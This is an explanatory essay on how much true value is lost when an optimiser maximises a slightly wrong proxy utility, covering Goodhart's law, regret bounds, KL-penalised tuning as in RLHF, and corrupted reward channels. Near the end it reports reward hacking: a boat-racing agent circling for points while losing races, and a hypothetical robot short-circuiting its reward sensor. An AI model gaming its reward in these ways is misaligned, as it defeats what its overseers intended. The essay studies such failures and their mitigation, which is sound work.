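# How much value is lost when an approximately correct utility function is optimised

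## Proxy, true utility and regret

Optimising by proxy means choosing the option that scores highest on a number that stands in for what matters. Suppose a research funder can pay for one of four proposals. It wants the most valuable one, but nobody can measure a proposal's value in advance, so the funder uses a program to predict a score for each and pays for the one with the highest score. The scores are slightly wrong. How much less valuable is the chosen proposal than the best of the four?

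The question comes partly from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people use it as a target. It also comes from a dispute among writers on artificial intelligence over whether a powerful optimiser with slightly wrong values would lose almost everything worth having.

Goodhart's law began as a joke about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had found a stable statistical relationship between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his work as one argument for lifting direct controls on credit in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relationship had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Much the same happened in most developed countries, and the breakdown was almost always worst for the central bank's preferred measure of money. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart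 (1997) recalls turning this into a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. The usual quotation from 1975, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) repeat in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

The more famous wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on auditing in British universities. She drew on Hoskin, who wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

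In Goodhart's own case, banks changed their behaviour once the controls had gone, competing for deposits in a way they had not before. Loss can also occur without any change in behaviour. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the cases in which somebody intervenes or reacts from those in which selection alone causes the loss. The funder's problem is of the selection kind, because the proposals and their scores stay fixed while someone picks from the top.

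### Four proposals

The true utility, u, is the function by which one ought to judge the outcomes. The proxy, û, is the function that the optimiser maximises in its place. The error is the difference, e = û − u, so it is positive where the proxy overrates an option. (Letters vary between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write M = G + ξ, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write U = X + V; both equations mean û = u + e.)

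| Proposal | True utility u | Proxy û | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| C | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 1 | 4 | +3 |

The program picks B, but the best proposal was A. Regret is the true utility of the best available option minus that of the option chosen, here 9 − 7 = 2. B's true utility is also 1 less than its score of 8, but this shortfall is not regret, because it would remain even if B had been the best of the four.

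The largest error in the table adds nothing to the regret. Proposal D's score is 3 points too high, but it still comes last. If the error were 8, D would score 9 and win, and regret would rise to 8, the worst possible result. The loss therefore depends on where the errors fall as well as how big they are, and a single number that summarises the errors can hide this. A uniform error bound, ε, is a number that no option's absolute error exceeds; the smallest such number for this table is 3. The average absolute error is 1.5. Both fairly describe how close the proxy is to the true utility, but neither equals the regret.

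### Why an error of 3 means nothing by itself

The zero and unit of a utility function are conventions. Only the order of the options and the relative sizes of the differences between them carry information. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but the warmer of two days is the same on both scales. If 100 is added to every proxy score, every error becomes about 100, but the program still picks B and regret is still 2. If all the numbers in the table are multiplied by 1,000, the errors and the regret grow a thousandfold, though nothing about the research has changed.

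Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC*, a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, that raw distance can mislead in both directions. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks behaviours. Conversely, a reward function with very small values is very close to its negative, but the two rank everything in opposite order. For example, if we divide the true utilities in the funder's table by 1,000, so that they run from 0.001 to 0.009, and use their negatives as the proxy, no error exceeds 0.018, but the program picks D, the worst of the four.

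An error therefore has to be compared with the range of attainable utility, which is the difference in utility between the best and worst available options. In the original table that range is 9 − 1 = 8, so a regret of 2 is a quarter of it.

The loss as a share of the range depends on the worst option on the list. If a fifth proposal is added with a true utility of −991 and a similarly low proxy score, the program still picks B and the funder still loses 2, but the range is now 1,000 and the loss is only 0.2 per cent of it. The loss can also be measured against the possible gain over a random pick, which brings 5.5 on average from the original four proposals. The best choice improves on that by 3.5 and the program's choice by only 1.5, so the funder loses 57 per cent of the possible gain. The program's choice and the regret are the same in all of these cases, so anyone who claims that a slightly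 wrong proxy loses "most of the value" should say what the value is a share of.

### Choices that follow one another

The funder made only one choice, but many systems choose repeatedly, and each choice changes what they can do next. The standard model for such repeated choices is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much.

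For example, suppose a machine has two states, working and broken, and γ is 0.9. While the machine works, the operator can run it slowly, which earns 2 per step and never breaks it, or fast, which earns 3 but breaks it with probability one half. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy π, written J(π), is the discounted sum of rewards that it earns on average:

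J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. Always running slowly earns 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …, which adds up to 20. Always running fast earns 3 now and then, with probability one half, faces the same prospect a step later, so that J = 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 × J and J is about 5.5. Policies can also mix. An operator who runs the machine slowly four times out of five, at random, gets a return of about 11.6.

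The terms from the funder's table also apply here, with policies as the options. True utility is the return under the true reward, the proxy is the return under the reward function the system was given, and regret is the best attainable J minus the J of the chosen policy. An operator who chooses running fast has a regret of about 14.5.

This setup also covers language models. Kwa and colleagues treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, which adds that token to the text. If the reward depends only on the finished text, one can also treat each complete text as a single option, which gives a table like the funder's but with an astronomical number of rows.

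### What "optimising harder" means

The simplest model of an optimiser evaluates every option and chooses the one with the highest û. It has no parameter for how hard it searches, so the only way to make it search harder is to give it more options.

A second model has a dial, because it keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold c and discards the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection pressure this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang set the fraction that survives, say the top 1 per cent, which comes to the same thing. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the model could describe a satisficing agent, one that takes a random action among those it finds acceptable. The quantity to watch is the average true utility of the options that remain, E[u | û ≥ c]. For the four proposals it goes like this:

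| Threshold c | Proposals kept | Average û | Average u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 6 | 5.5 |
| 4.5 | A, B, C | 6.67 | 7 |
| 7.5 | A, B | 7.75 | 8 |
| 8 | B | 8 | 7 |

The average proxy score rises at every step. True utility rises from 5.5 to 8, then falls to 7 at the last step. A funder who chose at random between the two highest-scoring options would do better, on average, than one who chose the highest-scoring option.

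The third model starts from a base policy, π₀, and penalises the optimiser for moving away from it. Suppose the funder's base policy picks each proposal with probability ¼. An option's density ratio, π(x)/π₀(x), is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. If the funder switches to tossing a coin between A and B, those two each have a density ratio of 2, while C and D have a ratio of 0.

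The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, turns these ratios into one number for the whole policy. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken under the new policy:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) ln(π(x)/π₀(x))

With the natural logarithm, the divergence is measured in nats. It is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for the coin toss between A and B, and ln 4, about 1.39 nats, for a policy of always choosing B. For decisions over time, Kwa and colleagues compute the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each state and average it over the states the new policy reaches.

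The optimiser then maximises

E[û] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

with the expectation taken under π, where β sets the price of departure. Compare just three policies: the random pick, the coin toss, and always B. At β = 5 the random pick comes out ahead, with 6 against 4.3 and 1.1. At β = 1 the coin toss leads with 7.1. At β = 0.1 departure is nearly free and always choosing B wins with 7.9. Lowering β is what optimising harder means in this model.

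Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this objective. Developers train a reward model on people's judgements of a language model's outputs, then tune the language model to score well on it. The base policy is the language model before tuning, and the penalty is meant to keep the tuned model's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In practice, developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

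A policy can have a low KL divergence from the base policy and still have a very high density ratio for some outputs. Suppose a new policy copies the base policy 99 per cent of the time and otherwise produces one particular text, which the base policy produces once in a million tries. The new policy is about 10,000 times as likely to produce that text as the base policy is. The divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio and this text has a weight of only one per cent in that average.

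### Heavy and light tails

Whether such rare texts matter depends on how large the errors on rare options can get. We can picture this by drawing options at random from the base policy, noting the error of each, and checking how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Any other distribution is light-tailed. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 is light-tailed, while a distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x² for all x ≥ 1 is heavy-tailed. The exponential variable exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 20 about once in 485 million. The heavy-tailed one exceeds 10 once in 100 draws and 20 once in 400. An error above 20 is therefore about 22,000 times rarer than an error above 10 in the first case,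 but only four times rarer in the second.

Some theorems require a stricter condition than a light tail in this sense, namely that the tail probability falls faster than every exponential. The normal distribution satisfies this condition, but the exponential distribution does not.

Kwa and colleagues note the standard result that if the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the most likely reason is one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. Since a proxy score is the sum of true utility and error, the heaviness of their tails affects whether a very high score is evidence of high utility or of large error.

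The errors on a finite set of options have a maximum, so their distribution cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. This applies to a language model with a limited text length, because it has finitely many possible outputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

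## When the proxy is close to the truth everywhere

The simplest guarantee for a wrong proxy assumes a uniform error bound, meaning that every option's score is within ε of its true utility. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring option then loses at most 2ε of true utility compared with the best option.

To see why, call the best option b and the chosen option a. At each of them u = û − e, so the regret is

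u(b) − u(a) = [û(b) − û(a)] + e(a) − e(b).

The optimiser chose a because nothing scores higher, so the bracket is zero or negative. Dropping it gives

u(b) − u(a) ≤ e(a) − e(b).

No error is above ε or below −ε, so the right-hand side is at most ε − (−ε) = 2ε.

The regret reaches the full 2ε only if the proxy is wrong by ε in opposite directions on two options. Suppose the true utilities are 1 and 1 − 2ε, and the proxy scores both options at 1 − ε. It underrates the better option by ε and overrates the worse one by ε, so they tie. If the optimiser picks the worse option, the regret is exactly 2ε. Raising the worse option's true utility and its score by the same tiny amount breaks the tie, so that option wins outright and the regret is just under 2ε. A bound that depends only on ε therefore cannot be smaller than 2ε.

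### Overrating and underrating

The second line of the proof, regret ≤ e(chosen) − e(best), is more informative than 2ε because it depends on the errors at only two options. The research funder's program chose proposal B, with an error of +1, over proposal A, with an error of −1.5, so this line bounds the regret at 2.5. The actual regret was 2, which is 0.5 lower because B outscored A by 0.5. The uniform bound for the same table, with ε = 3, is 6.

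Only the differences between errors matter, so adding 100 to every score caused the funder no loss. The spread of the errors (the largest minus the smallest) can therefore replace 2ε as the bound. In the funder's table, the spread is 4.5.

Underrating a bad option also causes no loss. If the program gave proposal D a score of −1,000 instead of 4, ε would jump to 1,001, but the funder would still get B. Underrating the best option can cause a loss, but if the winner is not overrated, the loss is no larger than the amount by which the best option was underrated. Overrating is more dangerous because an overrated option is more likely to win, and a single overrated option can cause a loss.

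Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give an example with 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The first action gives 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others does so with probability 0.01. The data consist of 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others. An optimiser that takes the action with the highest average reward in the data will almost never take the first. That action has almost certainly given 0 at least once, so its average is slightly below 1, whereas about ten of the others will have given 1 on their only trial and so have an average of exactly 1. The optimiser picks one of those, and its expected reward is 0.01 instead of 0.99, the worst possible result. Yet the average absolute error in the estimated rewards, taken over all 1,000 actions, is only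 about 0.02.

Buckman and colleagues prove a general bound that separates the two kinds of error. In the notation used here, it is

regret ≤ inf { [u(b) − u(x)] + [u(x) − û(x)] } + sup e(x),

where x runs over all the options. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value that the expression in braces takes, and the supremum (sup) is the highest value that the error takes. The first term adds an option's shortfall from the best to the amount by which the proxy underrates it. It is small if there is at least one good option that the proxy does not underrate by much. The second term is the largest overestimate anywhere, so it is small only if the proxy overrates no option by much.

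For the funder's proposals, the expression in braces is 1.5 for A, 1 for B, 4.5 for C and 5 for D. The lowest value is 1 and the largest overestimate is 3 (for D), so the bound is 4. This is better than 6 or 4.5, but still twice the actual regret.

The slack has a single source. In the braces u(x) cancels, which leaves u(b) − û(x), and this is lowest at the option with the highest score, the one the optimiser chooses. Adding the error at that option would give the regret exactly. The theorem adds the largest error anywhere instead, because nobody knows in advance which option will win or how wrong its score is. Equality therefore holds when the chosen option is also the most overrated one. (The example that the paper's appendix uses to show this has two options, worth 0 and 1, which both score 1. As printed, the tie goes to the better option, which makes the regret 0 and the bound 1. The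 two sides agree only if the tie goes to the worse option.)

### Variants of the bound

Real optimisers often stop before they find the highest-scoring option. If the option they choose scores within δ of the highest, the bracket in the proof is at most δ instead of at most zero, and the loss is at most 2ε + δ.

If the best option's true utility exceeds every other option's by more than 2ε, the optimiser loses nothing, because choosing any other option would mean a regret above 2ε. For the funder, A's true utility exceeds B's by 2, so any program whose errors were all below 1 would have picked A.

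The bound also holds when options are lotteries over outcomes. If the proxy is within ε of the truth at every outcome, its average over any lottery is within ε of the true average, so the same proof applies. Troffaes (2012), in *Finite approximations to coherent choice*, extends this to a decision maker whose probabilities are also slightly off. He measures errors in utility as shares of the range of utility that an option can produce across circumstances, so changing the zero or unit of utility makes no difference. If η is the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities, an option that is optimal under the approximation falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε + 2η + 4εη, as a share of the widest such range. With ε and η both at 1 per cent, that is about 4 per cent.

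The options can also be policies, if the error in each policy's return is at most ε. Bounding the error in each step's reward is a different assumption, because those errors add up over time.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of options or the power of the optimiser, so the same 2ε term applies to a choice among four proposals and to a search through every possible text. Searching harder makes δ smaller, so the guarantee improves. True utility can still fall along the way, as it did when the funder went from the top two proposals to the top one, but the total fall from any starting point is at most 2ε + δ.

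If the option that scores highest on the proxy has R less true value than the best option, the proxy must be off by R/2 or more on at least one of the two. This bears on the dispute over whether optimising slightly wrong values would lose almost everything. If it would, those values must be badly wrong about at least one option.

### What evidence could support the premise?

This all depends on knowing that the error is small at every option, including those nobody has looked at. Sometimes evidence can establish that. In statistical learning theory, the options are classifiers, rules that sort cases into two classes, and the proxy is a classifier's error rate on a random sample. *A second look at the theory of generalization*, a set of lecture notes from Georgia Tech, contains the same factor of two. The classifier with the lowest error rate on the sample has a true error rate at most 2ε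 above the lowest true error rate of any available classifier, where ε is the largest gap between any classifier's sample and true error rates.

Here a sample of moderate size can make ε small. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give a formula for how many examples suffice when the list of classifiers is finite. With a million classifiers, about 88,000 random examples are enough to be 95 per cent sure of choosing one within two percentage points of the best, and with a billion, about 122,000 are enough. The number of options does not appear in the 2ε bound, but it does affect how much evidence a given ε requires, though very little in this case.

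The evidence is so informative because each example tests every classifier. When the funder finds out how valuable one proposal turned out to be, however, that doesn't directly test the score of another.

Suppose two candidate utility functions agree on every option anyone has examined but differ by 8 on one that nobody has. The evidence fits both equally well, and any score the proxy gives the unexamined option is at least 4 away from one of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use similar pairs of functions to prove a "no free lunch" theorem for classifiers. If there are more than twice as many possible cases as training examples, then for any learning algorithm there is a task that some rule gets entirely right, but on which the algorithm has at least a one in seven chance of producing a rule that is wrong at least an eighth of the time. The learner needs some prior knowledge of the task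 to rule out such tasks.

One kind of prior knowledge is that the error is smooth, meaning it cannot change much between similar options. Checking a grid of options then also bounds the error between the grid points. But the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe each option. If there are d variables, each between 0 and 1, a grid with intervals of 0.1 takes about 10^d checks, which is 100 for two variables and 10 billion for ten.

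Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, prove that neural networks have the same problem. They assume the target function is known to be a ReLU network (a common type, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged) with a known number of layers and a limit on its coefficients. The learning algorithm can query the function's exact value at any point and choose each query based on earlier answers. Even so, the number of queries needed to guarantee a small error everywhere grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For 15 inputs, seven layers and coefficients of at most 2, guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 would take more queries than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The number of samples needed for a small mean squared error grows only polynomially with the number of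 inputs.

The gap between average and worst error can be large even for a function of one variable. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function on the interval from 0 to 1. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as big. Someone who used this network as a proxy and used its average error as ε would expect to lose at most 0.0056. Using the largest error gives the correct bound of 0.38, about an eighth of the function's range.

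The theorem is a worst-case result. It means that some networks of the given kind are impossibly hard to learn accurately everywhere, but the function that matters in a particular case may be much easier. Other kinds of knowledge about the function also help. For example, m samples determine a one-variable polynomial of degree below m. So someone who knows enough about the form of the true utility can obtain a uniform bound, but good results on a sample of options are not enough on their own to establish one.

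### Doing without accuracy everywhere

Under the bound that Buckman and colleagues prove, the proxy may not need to be close to the truth everywhere. The bound's second term contains only overestimates, and giving an option a low score avoids overestimating it, even when little is known about it. If no score is above the true utility, the second term is at most zero. The optimiser can then do well with just one option that is both good and accurately scored.

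In the example with 1,000 actions, this means replacing each average with a value that the true average very probably exceeds. With a standard confidence bound at the 95 per cent level for all the actions together, the first action's score falls by only about 0.02, because it has ten thousand trials. Each of the other actions has a single trial, which gives almost no information, so they all score 0, the lowest possible payoff, and the optimiser chooses the first action.

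More uncertain scores have to be reduced more. Subtracting the same large constant from every score also removes all overestimates, but it doesn't change which option is chosen, and it raises the first term of the bound by as much as it lowers the second. The payoffs also need a known lower limit, which is 0 in the example. If an untested option could be arbitrarily bad, the only safe score for it would rule it out.

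A cautious optimiser can lose value by passing over options that are excellent but poorly understood. A funder who had studied only proposal C closely, and gave the other three the lowest possible score, would fund C and lose 4.

Buckman and colleagues argue that caution is worth its drawbacks in most real tasks. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data usually contain little information about most of them, so a policy chosen because its value was overestimated will probably be bad. They tested this on a small grid world and four simplified Atari games, with algorithms that had to learn from a fixed set of recorded play. Taking the estimates at face value worked well when the recorded player had moved at random and so tried many different actions, but badly when the player was close to optimal, because the data then covered few of the alternatives. The cautious algorithms did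 about as well as the recorded player when it was good, and somewhat better when it was more random.

For the Atari games, the algorithm penalised departures from the recorded play instead of uncertainty, because there was no principled way to measure a neural network's uncertainty. In Freeway, one of the four games, this version barely improved on simple imitation, while the algorithm that applied no penalty to its estimates came close to optimal play when the recorded player was moderately random.

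## Small reward errors in decisions over time

People who write or train a reward function usually know, at best, its maximum error at a single step, so the 2ε bound must be extended to errors that recur at every step.

Write r for the true reward at a step and r̂ for the proxy reward, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε, whatever the state and action. Rewards don't affect the transitions, so a given policy visits the same states with the same probabilities under either reward function. Its two returns, J under r and Ĵ under r̂, therefore differ only by the errors it meets along the way:

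Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E[e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …]

where e₀ is the error r̂ − r at the first step, e₁ at the second, and so on. No error exceeds ε in size, so the sum is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ). Each policy is now an option with true utility J and proxy Ĵ, and the bound for a single choice gives

J(best) − J(chosen) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

If the process instead stops after H steps and rewards are not discounted, each return is off by at most Hε, so the loss is at most 2Hε.

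A small example reaches the bound. The agent's first action takes it into one of two states that it can never leave. One gives a reward of 0.51 at every step, including the first, and the other gives 0.49. The proxy assigns 0.50 to both, so ε is 0.01 and an agent optimising the proxy may choose either state. With γ = 0.99, the true returns are 51 and 49, so choosing the worse state loses 2, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100.

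The sum of errors also shows that an error affects a policy's return in proportion to the discounted time the policy spends where the error occurs. In the example of the machine that earns more per step when it runs fast but soon breaks, always running fast with γ = 0.9 gives about 1.8 discounted steps with a working machine and 8.2 with a broken one. If the proxy reward for a broken machine is 1.8 per step instead of 0, the proxy return of running fast rises by almost 15, from 5.5 to 20.2, and overtakes the 20 from running slowly. The operator then runs the machine fast, breaks it and loses 14.5 in true return. If the proxy reward were instead 1.8 too high for each fast step with a working machine, the proxy return of running fast would rise by only 3.3, and the operator would still run the machine slowly.

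### The loss as a share of what is at stake

With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 1/(1−γ). The bound divided by this maximum is 2ε, whatever the discount factor. With ε = 0.01, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the possible loss from 2 to 20 but also raises the maximum return from 100 to 1,000, so the possible loss is 2 per cent of the maximum in both cases. The same cancellation appears in a proof in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Along any path of T steps, a reward error of at most ε changes the discounted sum by at most Tε and the average reward per step by at most ε.

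This is only reassuring if the policies under consideration differ in return by an amount close to the maximum return. Suppose the first action earns either 1 or 0, and every later step earns 0.5 either way. The two policies' returns then differ by 1, whatever the discount factor γ. Suppose also that the proxy is wrong by only 0.006 on each later step, scoring those steps at 0.494 after the good action and 0.506 after the bad one. With γ = 0.99, these errors favour the bad action by a total of about 1.19, which outweighs its true disadvantage of 1, so the proxy ranks the bad action higher. The resulting loss is only 1 per cent of the maximum return, but it is the whole difference between the two policies.

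Discounting can also make the loss in return small when a policy fails completely. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, point out that when a task consists only of reaching a goal, a policy that never reaches it may have nearly the same return as one that goes straight there. For example, if γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 500 steps is worth only 0.0066 at the start. Under a proxy with a reward of 0.00007 per step for standing still, never moving would have a higher return than going to the goal. Singh and Yee recommend taking this effect into account when choosing payoffs and discount factors.

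### Errors in estimated values

So far the agent has found the exact best policy for the proxy reward. Many reinforcement learning systems take a shortcut. They learn an estimate V̂(s) of the best return attainable from each state s, and then take whichever action looks best one step ahead, counting its immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the state it leads to. If V̂ is within ε_V of the true optimal value at every state, and the immediate rewards are right, Singh and Yee prove that this policy loses at most

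2γε_V/(1−γ).

The proof starts from the state where the policy's loss is largest, with L denoting that loss. According to V̂, the policy's action there is at least as good as the best action. Errors in V̂ can distort this comparison by at most 2γε_V, which happens when V̂ overrates the state the chosen action leads to and underrates the state the best action leads to. From the next state the policy loses at most L, which discounting reduces to γL. So L ≤ 2γε_V + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

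The formula looks almost the same as the one for reward errors, but ε_V is an error in a whole return, so a value estimate with a small relative error can lose the agent almost all of the attainable return. Suppose there are two rooms and γ is 0.99. In the good room, every step earns 1. In the bad room, the agent can walk to the good room, which also earns 1, or stay put, which earns 0.01. The best attainable return is 100 from either room. Suppose V̂ is 99.5 for the good room and 100.5 for the bad room, so that each estimate is off by half a per cent. Walking and staying then look equally good from the bad room, because 1 + 0.99 × 99.5 and 0.01 + 0.99 × 100.5 both equal 99.505. An agent that always breaks the tie by staying gets a return of 1 instead of 100. This loss of 99 equals Singh and Yee's bound for ε_V = 0.5.

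If the immediate rewards are also wrong by up to ε, the bound becomes (2γε_V + 2ε)/(1−γ). It is tempting to use this to work out what a wrong reward function costs. An error of ε per step puts the optimal values off by at most ε/(1−γ), and substituting this for ε_V gives

2ε/(1−γ)².

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 200, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100. The direct argument gives a bound of 2.

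The longer route loses a factor of 100 because Singh and Yee's theorem allows for any pattern of errors in V̂, including the one in the two rooms, where the agent keeps expecting a high return that never arrives. Values computed exactly from a slightly wrong reward function can't follow that pattern. Each value is the sum of the proxy rewards that the plan would collect, so staying in the bad room could be valued at 100.5 only if the proxy gave about 1 per step for staying instead of 0.01. The squared factor is therefore no reason to think that small reward errors are dangerous over long horizons. It does apply if a system has both a wrong reward function and value estimates for which only the largest error is known.

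Another practical difficulty is that nobody can measure ε_V without knowing the optimal values. Singh and Yee instead calculate an upper limit on ε_V by recomputing each state's value looking one step ahead and dividing the largest change by 1−γ. In the two rooms, the largest change is 0.995, so the limit is 99.5, though the real error is 0.5.

These are all worst cases, and large errors can be harmless. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, consider a choice between two actions with true rewards of 20 and 18, and a learner whose model assumes that the first reward is three times the second. Every version of this model gets at least one reward wrong by 8.5 or more, over four times the difference between the true rewards. But the fitted model ranks the first action higher whatever mixture of the two actions supplies the data, so the learner chooses correctly. They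 also give conditions under which a common learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a Markov decision process despite arbitrarily large errors in its value estimates.

### Errors about what actions lead to

An agent can also have the right reward function but a wrong model of the world. The standard result here is the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh, which gives a level of model accuracy that keeps every policy's return in the model within a margin λ of its true return. Let N be the number of states, T the number of steps after which the remaining rewards add up to less than λ, and G the largest possible return over T steps. It is enough for every transition probability and expected reward to be accurate to within a constant times (λ/(NTG))². For rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, T is about 460, so this condition is extremely strict. Kearns and Singh wanted to show that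 the number of trials an agent needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and a loose bound was enough for that.

Later versions are easier to compare with the reward bound. Let τ be the largest difference between the model and reality in the probability of any set of next states, for any state and action. At each step, a wrong prediction of the next state can change the expected return by at most τ times the largest possible return, 1/(1−γ). Summed over all steps with discounting, the error in a policy's return is at most γτ/(1−γ)². *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this bound grows with the square of the horizon and that reward error is less severe. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 99, while the largest possible return is 100.

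*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) shows that the usual bounds are loose and become vacuous for large discount factors. It gives a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the transition error, but the loss can still be large. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step but has a 1 per cent chance of breaking permanently after each one. With γ = 0.99, a model that leaves out the breakdowns predicts a return of 100, but the true figure is about 50. (If the chance of a breakdown were 2 per cent, the true return would be about 34, so doubling the model's error adds only a third to the overestimate.) An agent that trusts the model would prefer this machine to a reliable one that earns 0.99 per step and would lose about 49, whereas an error of 0.01 in the rewards could cause a loss of at most 2.

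Reward errors also stop accumulating if the reward comes only once, at the end, as when a language model is scored on its finished text. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses this distinction between repeated and one-time errors to compare two ways of choosing among candidate actions. One is to simulate H steps ahead and evaluate the result on a scale from 0 to 1, in which case the simulation error counts up to H times but the evaluation error only once. The other is to predict each candidate's value directly. If all the errors are 0.01 and H is 20, the bound on the loss is 0.42 for simulation and 0.02 for direct prediction. However, a direct prediction may be harder to get right to within 0.01.

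### One badly wrong state

The reward bound requires the proxy's error to be small in every state. Suppose an agent can choose at the start which of 1,000 states to spend all its time in. The proxy reward is exactly right in 999 of them, and the best of these gives a reward of 1 per step. The last state is absorbing and has a true reward of 0, but its proxy reward is 1.01. With γ = 0.99, the proxy return is 101 for this state and 100 for the best of the others. The agent therefore chooses this state and gets a true return of 0 instead of 100.

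The average error over the 1,000 states is about 0.001. Using that figure as ε would suggest a loss of at most 0.2. The largest error, 1.01, gives a bound of 202, which is correct but useless. The average fails because it weights all states equally, while the agent spends all its time in the one state where the proxy is wrong. If the agent could spend only a single step there, the error would count only once, and the agent could lose at most about 1.

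Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study states of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They call a state corrupt if the reward that the agent observes there differs from the true reward. In one of their examples, an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat racing game learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a hypothetical house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is always within ε of the true one, but rejected this because all of their examples violate it.

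The assumption is also doubtful for reward functions inferred from people's behaviour. Such inference needs a model of how behaviour relates to preferences. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no realistic model will be entirely right outside very narrow domains. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward.

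Everitt and colleagues prove that if the corruption can take any form, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy, so no agent can be guaranteed to do well. For any world with true rewards r between 0 and 1, there is another with true rewards 1 − r in which the corruption produces exactly the same observations. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. The robot, for example, cannot rule out that the shower reading is correct and its reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

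Their next theorem is more surprising because it shows that regret can be high even under assumptions that make the problem much easier. Only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common (at least half of the possibly corrupt states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least nine tenths have at least 0.1, and so on). In some such class of environments, an agent that maximises observed reward has a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of possibly corrupt states. With 1,000 of them, that is 0.999 out of a maximum of 1. This takes only two corrupt states, one with the highest observed reward but the lowest true reward, and the other with the reverse.

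An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do equally badly. Once it has visited every state, it settles on the one that its prior beliefs and the observations favour. Another world in the class produces the same observations but has the lowest true reward in that state. (The theorem excludes priors so uniform that no state ever comes out ahead.)

Choosing less greedily helps here. Everitt and colleagues consider quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and then stays in the one it picked. With 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.955. At least 45 states score that highly, and at most two of them are corrupt, so the agent probably picks a good one. Its average regret is at most about 0.09, or about 0.06 if only one state is corrupt. This guarantee requires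 that good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones and that the agent can stay in the state it picks. Everitt and colleagues say the second condition rarely holds outside toy problems, and their version of quantilisation for more general environments has a much weaker bound.

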